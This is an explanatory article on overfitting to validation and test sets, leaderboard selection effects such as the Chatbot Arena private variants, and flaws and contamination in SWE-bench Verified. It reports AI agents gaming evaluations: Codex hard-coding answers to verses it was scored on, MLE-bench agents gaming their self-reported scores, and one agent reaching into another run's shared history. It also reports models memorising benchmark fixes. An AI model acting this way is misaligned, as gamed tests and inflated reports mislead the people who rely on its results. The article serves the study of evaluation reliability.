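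Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 leaderboard labels, with another 8,000 labels held back. Under Kaggle's usual scheme, the leaderboard score kept improving while accuracy on the held-back labels stayed at about 50%. With a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, scores stayed accurate to within chance variation, even after they adapted the attack to it. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that using the Ladder does no harm.

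Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) addresses the same problem in data analysis generally. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an exact experiment in advance, would solve the problem but is too restrictive for most modern analysis. The post instead proposes checking conclusions, however analysts reached them, against a protected set of data.

Blum and Hardt also thought the Ladder might explain why reuse often does little damage. A researcher who only checks whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect already using the Ladder.

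### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

That idea is hard to test on people because they cannot forget the results they have seen, but an AI agent can start again with no memory of earlier runs. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to measure how much information a successful search takes from the validation set.

One agent, the explorer, received a training set and could edit and run its own training code for up to several hundred rounds. After each round it saw a validation score, but never the validation examples. Every new best score counted as a checkpoint. A second agent read the explorer's records and compressed the strategy behind each checkpoint into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the reproducer, received only the note and the training data, and had to rebuild the model. All three were copies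 of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

The eight datasets included census records, film reviews, ImageNet and a language-modelling task. The reproducers matched 38 of 41 checkpoints, with the three failures on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues also tried notes of up to 64 tokens, and the reproducers again matched 38. Even these longer notes were terse. One for CIFAR-10 named a familiar type of image network, the sizes of its layers and a few training settings. In the language-modelling task, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, and its strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens, the note lost details such as the batch size, and performance collapsed.

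The notes did carry information. Reproducers given a blank note did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt on the six datasets where Bertran and colleagues tested this.

A reproducer counted as matching the explorer if it came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, which is generous. On CIFAR-10, where the best models scored about 94%, a reproducer could fall more than four points short and still pass, and ordinary reuse of a validation set may well inflate scores by less than that. The explorer's scores on data it never saw are stronger evidence, because they stayed close to its validation scores on all eight datasets.

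In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorer even less information, replacing the scores with a stricter version of the Ladder that returned only "improved" or "not improved". On the held-out data of all eight datasets, the explorer did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. Most of the useful choices must have made a large enough difference for one bit of feedback to identify them.

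### Why short descriptions generalize

A note of 32 tokens has room for a type of network and a learning rate, but not for the quirks of 5,000 validation examples. The theorem behind both experiments turns this into the same kind of count as Blum and Hardt's. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a list of possible descriptions, fixed before anyone sees the validation data, and suppose each description leads to one model. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of those models has a validation error within

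$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. The agent may use the validation set however it likes to choose among the descriptions, since the bound already covers all of them.

For the one-bit Ladder, the description is the record of which submissions counted as improvements. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways, so there are about 14 million possible records up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound for the seventh model is 4.7 points, and a sharper calculation roughly halves it on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was high. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

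This guarantee covers the explorer's own models, provided that the limits of 50 and seven were set in advance. The guarantee for the 32-token notes is weaker. It covers only the reproducer's model, so a close match suggests that the explorer's model is sound but doesn't prove it. The bound is also very loose. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is about 20 points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 points with 50,000. Most 32-token strings are gibberish that no agent would write, so a bound that gave more weight to plausible notes would be tighter, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build one.

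Both guarantees assume that the agent learns about the validation data only through the permitted channel. All but one of the datasets were public, and Claude may have seen some of the validation examples during its own training. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers improved gradually and that very short notes failed, and they would expect neither if Claude simply remembered the best answer. They accept that only datasets newer than the model could settle the question.

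They also tested whether compression fails when an explorer overfits. They told explorers to maximise the validation score by any means and let them read the validation examples. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, to reward memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Reproducers working from 128-token notes fell short of the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

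That result was almost certain because the explorers had mostly raised their scores by training on the validation examples, while the reproducers didn't have those examples and had instructions to ignore any mention of them. The method detects blatant copying, but this test provides little evidence about whether it would detect a score inflated by one or two points.

### Models that make the same mistakes

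A rival explanation concerns the models instead of the strategies. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and recorded how often both were right or both were wrong about a photograph. This happened 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the photographs, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

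Testing many similar models is less likely to overfit a test set than testing many dissimilar ones. If two models almost always succeed and fail together, a test set that overstates one's accuracy will overstate the other's by about the same amount, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading score. The standard bound exaggerates the risk because it adds up every model's risk as if the models had nothing in common. For 50,000 test photographs and an allowed error of one percentage point, it permits testing about 257,000 models. Accounting for the models' measured similarity permits about four times as many.

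Allowing four times as many models is a small gain because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models. For a thousand models and 10,000 test items, the bound would fall only from 2.3 points to about 2.15. Mania and colleagues get a much larger number, around 100 million models, by also assuming that some photographs are easy for every model and that models make independent mistakes on the rest. Real ImageNet models do not quite fit this assumption because they tend to agree on the hard photographs too, but more agreement should make overfitting even harder.

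None of these counts allows for adaptive choice. Mania and colleagues also have a theorem for adaptive choice, but it requires similarity among all the models a researcher might have tried under any possible sequence of scores, and they could measure only the models a search had actually visited. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, twenty models picked at random were right or wrong together 97.5% of the time. Independent models of the same accuracy would have agreed about 94% of the time, so much of that agreement comes from the models' accuracy.

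The two explanations are compatible, and neither study compared them. An agent that chooses among a few standard designs will produce strategies that are easy to describe and models that resemble one another. For AI agents, the evidence is stronger for the short-description explanation, because Bertran and colleagues restricted the information and observed the effect. Mania and colleagues studied only image classifiers and did not establish why those classifiers are so similar.

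### Tuning directly on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of breaking the textbook rule against tuning hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The researchers ran 30 trials for each of eight models on each of five image and language benchmarks. Each trial drew a new split of the data and trained the model with 30 random settings, for a total of 36,000 training runs. They then compared the setting that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

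Choosing settings on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark. But in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average advantage was smaller than the standard deviation between trials. On CIFAR-10, there was no advantage in 48% of trials, almost always because the same setting scored best on both the validation and test sets. The models' rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to report such tuning openly.

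Choosing settings by their test scores can never lower the reported score, while noise between trials is as likely to lower it as to raise it. A paper that tunes its own method on the test set but tunes rival methods properly will therefore still be biased in its own favor. The experiment also tried only 30 random settings, whereas an agent that reads each score and rewrites its code in response runs far more experiments, and more targeted ones.

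### When selection misled

MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 machine learning contests adapted from Kaggle, gives agents medals for results that would have placed well. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing each agent's final entry by its test score, instead of its validation score, raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner. Some of the gap would exist even if the validation scores contained only random noise, because choosing by test score always picks the entry that does best on the test.

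*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it ran the final test on each chosen program only once. The study had agents improve a strong existing program that predicts properties of molecules, such as how quickly the body clears a drug. In separate searches, the agents could change how the program described molecules, rewrite the model's code, or add measurements from outside sources. The table gives the average improvement over the original program on the validation data and on held-out data.

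| Test collection | Molecule descriptions | Model code | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 properties) | 1.3% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 0.3% | 3.2% → 1.3% |
| MoleculeNet (10 properties) | 2.0% → 1.0% | 1.8% → 2.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Polaris (4 properties) | 2.8% → −1.4% | 6.6% → 4.2% | 2.2% → −1.9% |

The model-code search had 100 trials on TDC. Its validation gain rose steadily to 4.1%, the largest on that benchmark, while its held-out gain stayed near zero. Ning and colleagues suspect that the search was picking up noise in small validation sets. The splits may also have contributed, because they grouped molecules by core structure instead of dividing them at random. The validation and test molecules therefore came from slightly different populations, while the bounds above require both sets to come from the same one.

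The loss on Polaris probably has a different cause. The agents added measurements from laboratory tests that did not match the ones behind the Polaris data, which helped on the validation set and hurt on the held-out set. A filter had already removed any molecule that appeared in the test set. Without such a filter, agents that search for outside data can easily bring in the test answers. This filter rejected three files that contained between 64% and 89% of the relevant test molecules.

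Ning and colleagues call their safeguard held-out certification. The agents first search on the validation data. The researchers then freeze the chosen program, retrain it and score it once on test labels that were never read during the search. Unlike the Ladder, which limits what the agents can learn while they search, certification leaves the search unrestricted. However, each test set can be used for only one round of search, because if the agents see the result and continue, the test set becomes another validation set.

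Agents can also overfit by writing overly specific instructions. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's prompt after studying its failures. GEPA raised the agent's success rate from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks used for tuning. On a larger set that added new tasks, the tuned agent scored 54.5% and the original 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, many of them lessons about particular tasks, as the short-description theory would predict. But the evidence is thin, because the percentages are consistent with two attempts at each of 12 tasks at first and 22 later. The gain would then amount to two extra successes, and the later shortfall to one. All three researchers work for RELAI, whose competing method performed best.

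In the clearest case of memorising, the agents could see the answers. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran a loop modelled on Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a program and keeps any change that improves its score. The program had to use an error-filled transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone had recited. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to an hour, and were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked with. Whenever the program made a mistake, the error report included the correct verse.

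Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, including one in a rule that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer, while Claude Code's programs contained none. Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, and it gained most of its final advantage later.

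Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the study with 107 recordings held out. They removed the correct verses from the error reports, told both agents about the held-out recordings, and separated the runs from one another. (Codex had found another run's unfinished work through shared version history, and Claude Code had saved notes for future runs.) The hardcoded verse numbers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is unclear which one was responsible.

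In two of its three runs, Codex still pushed its score on the visible recordings much lower than Claude Code did, but this time the extra effort did no harm. Its average held-out error at identifying verses and dividing up the transcript was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Codex fell behind on the overall score because one of its runs mistook ordinary speech for recitation, and the held-out set had only two recordings of ordinary speech, so each counted heavily. Three runs per agent are too few to conclude much about the agents in general from either comparison.

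The best of these programs has since replaced a hand-built one in a real app. Its error score on the held-out recordings was 0.079, against 0.760 for the old program, but 0.5 of that difference came from a single recording that the old program misclassified as recitation. Accuracy in identifying verses rose from 82.9% to 94.3%. Askarbekuly and colleagues chose the new program partly for its held-out score, so that score is no longer an independent test.

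## Leaderboards where only the best result is reported

Selective reporting, unlike adaptive overfitting, can inflate a score even if nobody learns anything from the test. In a milder version, researchers often tune their own method carefully and compare it with untuned older methods in their papers.

### Old methods that nobody had tuned

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) audited research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a deep learning method for picking the best few items for each user. They could reproduce only seven. To count as reproducible, a paper needed working code and at least one of its original datasets, and researchers had 30 days to supply anything missing.

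"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" reran seven neural recommendation methods with the settings that the original papers had reported as best, and compared them with simple older methods. One of these was nearest-neighbour recommendation, which suggests items that appeal to the same people as the items a user already likes. This time the simple methods were tuned too, with 35 settings tried for each. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to them. The exception, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

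Some of the original comparisons had other problems. Two papers had used test results to decide how long to train. Another, on a method called SpectralCF, supplied its own split of film ratings into training and test data. SpectralCF beat the best simple method by about 50% on that split, but the distribution of film popularity in the test set was very different from that of a random sample. On new random splits the advantage disappeared, and SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular films to everyone.

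Weak comparisons also spread from paper to paper. Several later papers treated one of the seven methods, neural collaborative filtering, as the one to beat, although simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and the linear model beat it on the other. A larger audit, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

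*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined metric learning, which trains networks to place similar pictures close together for uses such as image search and face recognition. Metric learning methods differ mainly in their loss function, the formula that penalises the network's mistakes during training. Many papers claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006.

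Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 loss functions, plus one loss combined with a method for choosing training pairs. They ran everything in their own code, so their audit does not show how many papers are reproducible. Every method started from the same network and got 50 rounds of automatic tuning on validation data, then ten training runs with the best settings. The table shows how often the picture closest to a test picture belonged to the same class.

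| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the 14 methods |
|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1% | 68.1% (contrastive loss) |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8% | 85.5% (CosFace, 2018) |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1% | 76.2% (ArcFace, 2019) |

The gains of three or four points on cars and products are well outside the margins of error, but far smaller than a doubling. Much of the claimed progress came from the low scores reported for older methods. Some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only a small part of the information in each batch of pictures, and most later papers copied the numbers without rerunning the method. A widely cited 2017 paper also used a stronger network than competing methods did. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on the birds, compared with 41.1% for the network used by the competing methods.

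Training every method with the same setup can still be unfair, because the setup may suit some methods better than others. FastAP was one of the weakest methods when Musgrave and colleagues trained on batches of 32 images, but it caught up with the others on the bird dataset when the researchers used batches of 256.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

With a public leaderboard, developers no longer run their rivals' systems themselves. The best-known one for language models is Chatbot Arena, which launched in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are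 revealed affect the rankings.

Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$. On a scale like the one for chess ratings, where $R_i$ is the rating and $\pi_i = 10^{R_i/400}$, the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

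A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead about 53%.

These ratings are estimates whose precision depends on the number of votes. After $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points, so the rating has a standard error of roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes.

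### Llama 4 and the private variants

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* put this slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported that testers then noticed that the version on the Arena was not the one Meta had released. The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the Arena version's battles. The Decoder (2025) found that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

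In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did attribute the score to an "experimental chat version". The ordinary version placed 32nd when the operators added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

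Voters preferred the experimental version, so its rating may well have been accurate, but Meta had used that rating to promote a different model. The episode also raises a question about the leaderboard's construct validity, because a model can apparently gain many places by changing its style.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 variants privately on the Arena before the launch. Companies could test unreleased models under codenames, see the results, and publish only the score of the model they chose to release. To find these models, the team collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. The team attributed ten to Google and none to any university. Models can be wrong about their own origins, so these counts are approximate. They also leave out Arena's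 specialised leaderboards, including the one for images, where Meta had another 16 variants.

### The best of 25

Suppose a company tests 25 variants that are all equally good, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. Any one variant has only about a 2% chance of scoring 20 or more points too high. With 25 variants, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them will. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve with standard error $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ ratings will on average be too high by

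$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is again its cumulative version. For 25 variants the integral is 1.97, so the winner looks about 20 points better than it is.

| Variants tested | Expected inflation, with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 25 | 20 |
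| 50 | 22 |

The first few variants account for most of the inflation, so limiting each company to ten variants instead of 25 would reduce it by only about a quarter. Collecting new votes on the winner works better, because its earlier luck does not affect them. If the winner keeps its original 1,200 votes and gains 2,000 new ones, the expected inflation falls from 20 points to about 7, or to zero if the operators discard the original votes.

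A similar problem affects ordinary leaderboards with no private testing, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auction theory. It examined 13 increases in a leaderboard's top score. The median increase was 0.8 percentage points, and seven of the 13 were smaller than the estimated inflation due to luck. Keeping the questions secret does not reduce this error, which comes from the limited number of questions.

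### The operators' reply

Singh and colleagues estimate in their summary of findings that privately testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their main text they estimate that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Both figures come from simulations. Arena's operators objected in their published reply that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the choice of width entirely determined the result. The operators' own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives about 14, which is much closer to the operators' estimate than to either simulated figure.

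A 50-point gain from picking the best of 20 variants would require their ratings to have a spread of about 27 points. Chance alone would cause that much spread only if each variant had as few as about 170 votes. The larger figures therefore make sense only if voters like some variants more than others, in which case choosing the best one is partly a real improvement. The operators also make this argument, saying that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

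That is a better response to the charge of inflation than to the charge of unfairness. Singh and colleagues also simulated a contest in which a weaker family of models beat a stronger one because the weaker family's maker could test several variants and the stronger family's maker could submit only one. Under those conditions, the leaderboard would reward the number of attempts as well as model quality, even if every published rating were accurate.

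The two sides also disagreed about a small experiment on the real Arena. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators correctly replied that this was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals extended about 20 points either way and overlapped. But a company exploits that noise when it publishes only the higher of two scores. Two different candidates for another model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that probably reflects a real difference as well as noise.

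The operators said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that in 2025 they had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Cohere has a stake in the dispute, because it competes on the Arena and employed eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the company's submissions and say it had tested no private variants before their study.

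The operators also said the policy was not secret. The rules that LMSYS (2024), which then ran the Arena, published that March do describe anonymous tests with private results. However, the operators promised that a future version would explicitly say companies could test multiple variants, so the earlier wording was evidently unclear on this point.

### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives companies data, because each battle sends them a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Companies that serve a model through their own interface see every prompt sent to it, while those whose models run elsewhere may get only a fifth of the prompts. Popular companies' models also appeared more often. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.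 The operators replied that they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

The Arena's operators also said that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena, and accused the study of counting only 8.8%. The gap comes mostly from how the models are categorized. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and, separately, 29.7% to models whose weights are public under more restrictive terms. These add up to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

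To find out how much Arena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena battles. They tested each against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
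| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. If human voters had responded the same way, the improvement would be worth about 200 rating points, or ten times the effect of picking the best of 25.

The operators objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation was measured on models in general and may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on such data helps with Arena-style prompts. It is weaker evidence of how much the improvement would carry over to real voters, and it does not show that the companies trained on the data they received.

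Removing models can distort the ratings too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four invented models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four. The simulation shows that removing models can distort the ratings, but not how much it affected the real leaderboard.

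### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every private score and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The operators adopted neither proposal. The April 30, 2026, rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let companies test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is finished. An undated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these provisions.

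Other rules are stricter than before. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a rating. If some of them date from before its release, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The operators first proposed this label only for companies that tested more than ten variants at once. The rule now covers more cases but no longer specifies how many new votes are enough. A company that wants a score before its official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, which addresses what went wrong with Llama 4. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and now publishes the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

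The marking helps only readers who notice it, and a launch announcement can still quote a preliminary score. The operators also now sell private evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to avoid rules they would dislike.

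### Four launches in one week

Arena at least collects all its votes in one place. For many other tests, AI companies run their own models and publish the scores themselves. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the announcements of four models released in the same week that September. On DeepSWE, a benchmark for AI agents that write software, the companies reported these scores:

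| Company | Model | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 67.4% |

The companies ran the models under different conditions, which they only partly disclosed, even though the comparison looks like a leaderboard. An agent's score depends on limits on time and computing, and on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and controls when it retries. Companies can tune the harness and limits for their own new model while taking rivals' scores from public leaderboards or earlier announcements, much as the metric learning papers copied old numbers for the contrastive loss.

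Reported scores for the same model can differ widely. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Opus 5 model and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus 5 leads in both announcements, but a reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta would conclude that OpenAI's model was far ahead. The top three scores on DeepSWE are within two points of one another. By comparison, Marie notes that SWE-agent, an earlier harness for coding tasks, improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance by 10.7 points without changing the model.

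## SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that leaked into training data

Even if the companies in Marie's comparison had all used the same harness, their scores would have depended on the quality of the tasks and the grading. Both were flawed in SWE-bench Verified, which for about 18 months was the standard test of how well AI agents repair software. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how AI companies advertised their scores on it and customers used such scores to choose products.

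### From a repair to a task

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Someone reports a bug, and another programmer submits a repair, usually with new tests (short programs that check whether the code works correctly). SWE-bench pairs these reports with their repairs.

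According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), an agent gets a bug report and the project's code from before a human fixed the bug. The agent edits the code, which is then run against hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix, so they check that the bug is gone. Others pass on both versions, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

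Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, and had no reason to allow for other ways of fixing the same bug. In a task from the scikit-learn library, the tests check for a warning message whose exact wording came from a discussion that the agent never sees.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the bug report was and on how likely the tests were to reject a good repair. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the review removed 68.3% in all. Of the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept as many of the hardest as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

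OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from the new set's larger share of quick repairs. But scores also rose among tasks that the developers had judged equally difficult, as expected if the review had removed impossible ones.

### The audit of February 2026

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

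In 49 of those, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the repair. One example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name, although the bug report never mentions it. An agent that fixes the diagrams using a function with any other name fails, because the test file crashes before checking any diagrams.

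In another 26 tasks the tests were too wide, checking for things the agent had not been asked to do. Sympy, a library for algebra, has a function that finds every $x$ for which $x^n$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $p$. A user noticed that it missed the solution $x = 0$ when $n = 5$, $a = 289$ and $p = 17$. Zero is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, so both remainders are zero. The human repair fixed this and two other reported problems, and the hidden tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only the missing zero. Models often fixed that correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

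OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, more than the 5 to 10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". All 82 tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that reviewers miss such faults because some become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

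### What the models remembered

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required an option called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1, a detail found in the project's release notes.

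To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on every task. GPT-5 had access to the official repair and 15 turns to try different approaches. OpenAI used a separate model to rate how much each answer revealed, and in the strongest cases another check ruled out that GPT-5 had given too much away.

All three models had memorized some fixes. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of one task description and produced the exact fix, including a condition the fragment did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by another fix and quoted a programmer's comment from that fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the task description and the fix, including line numbers.

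A model might guess a short repair from general experience, but it could hardly guess a comment or a line number. The identification codes include the number of the original repair on GitHub, so Gemini may have learned the answer there rather than from a copy of the benchmark. Either way, the answer was in its training data. OpenAI published striking examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered. Also, a model that can recite a repair when questioned does not necessarily use it when solving the task.

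### Why no single discount corrects the score

Narrow and wide tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. The two faults interact because a model that remembers the original fix can meet requirements missing from the task description.

If the 82 flawed tasks are impossible to solve without remembering the repairs, a model with no such memory could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The table compares two imaginary models. The second remembers the answers to 31 flawed tasks, the same number that GPT-5.2 solved.

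| | No memory of repairs | Some memory of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair tasks solved, out of 418 | 400 | 369 |
| Flawed tasks solved, out of 82 | 0 | 31 |
| Published score | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate on fair tasks | 95.7% | 88.3% |

Both models score 80%, although the first is better at repairing software. Subtracting a few points from every score to allow for contamination would penalise the first model for something it did not do. Adding points to allow for bad tests would reward the second model for tasks it had already passed. Deleting the flawed tasks would help in this example, but in practice memory also helps models with fair tasks, by an amount nobody has measured.

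### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. Another 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups, and Scale holds back the remaining 858. The public tasks come from projects whose licences make companies wary of training on them. The official fixes are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, averaging 107 lines across four files. Experts rewrote vague task descriptions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers would have discarded those tasks. When SWE-bench Pro launched, the best models scored about 23% on it and above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

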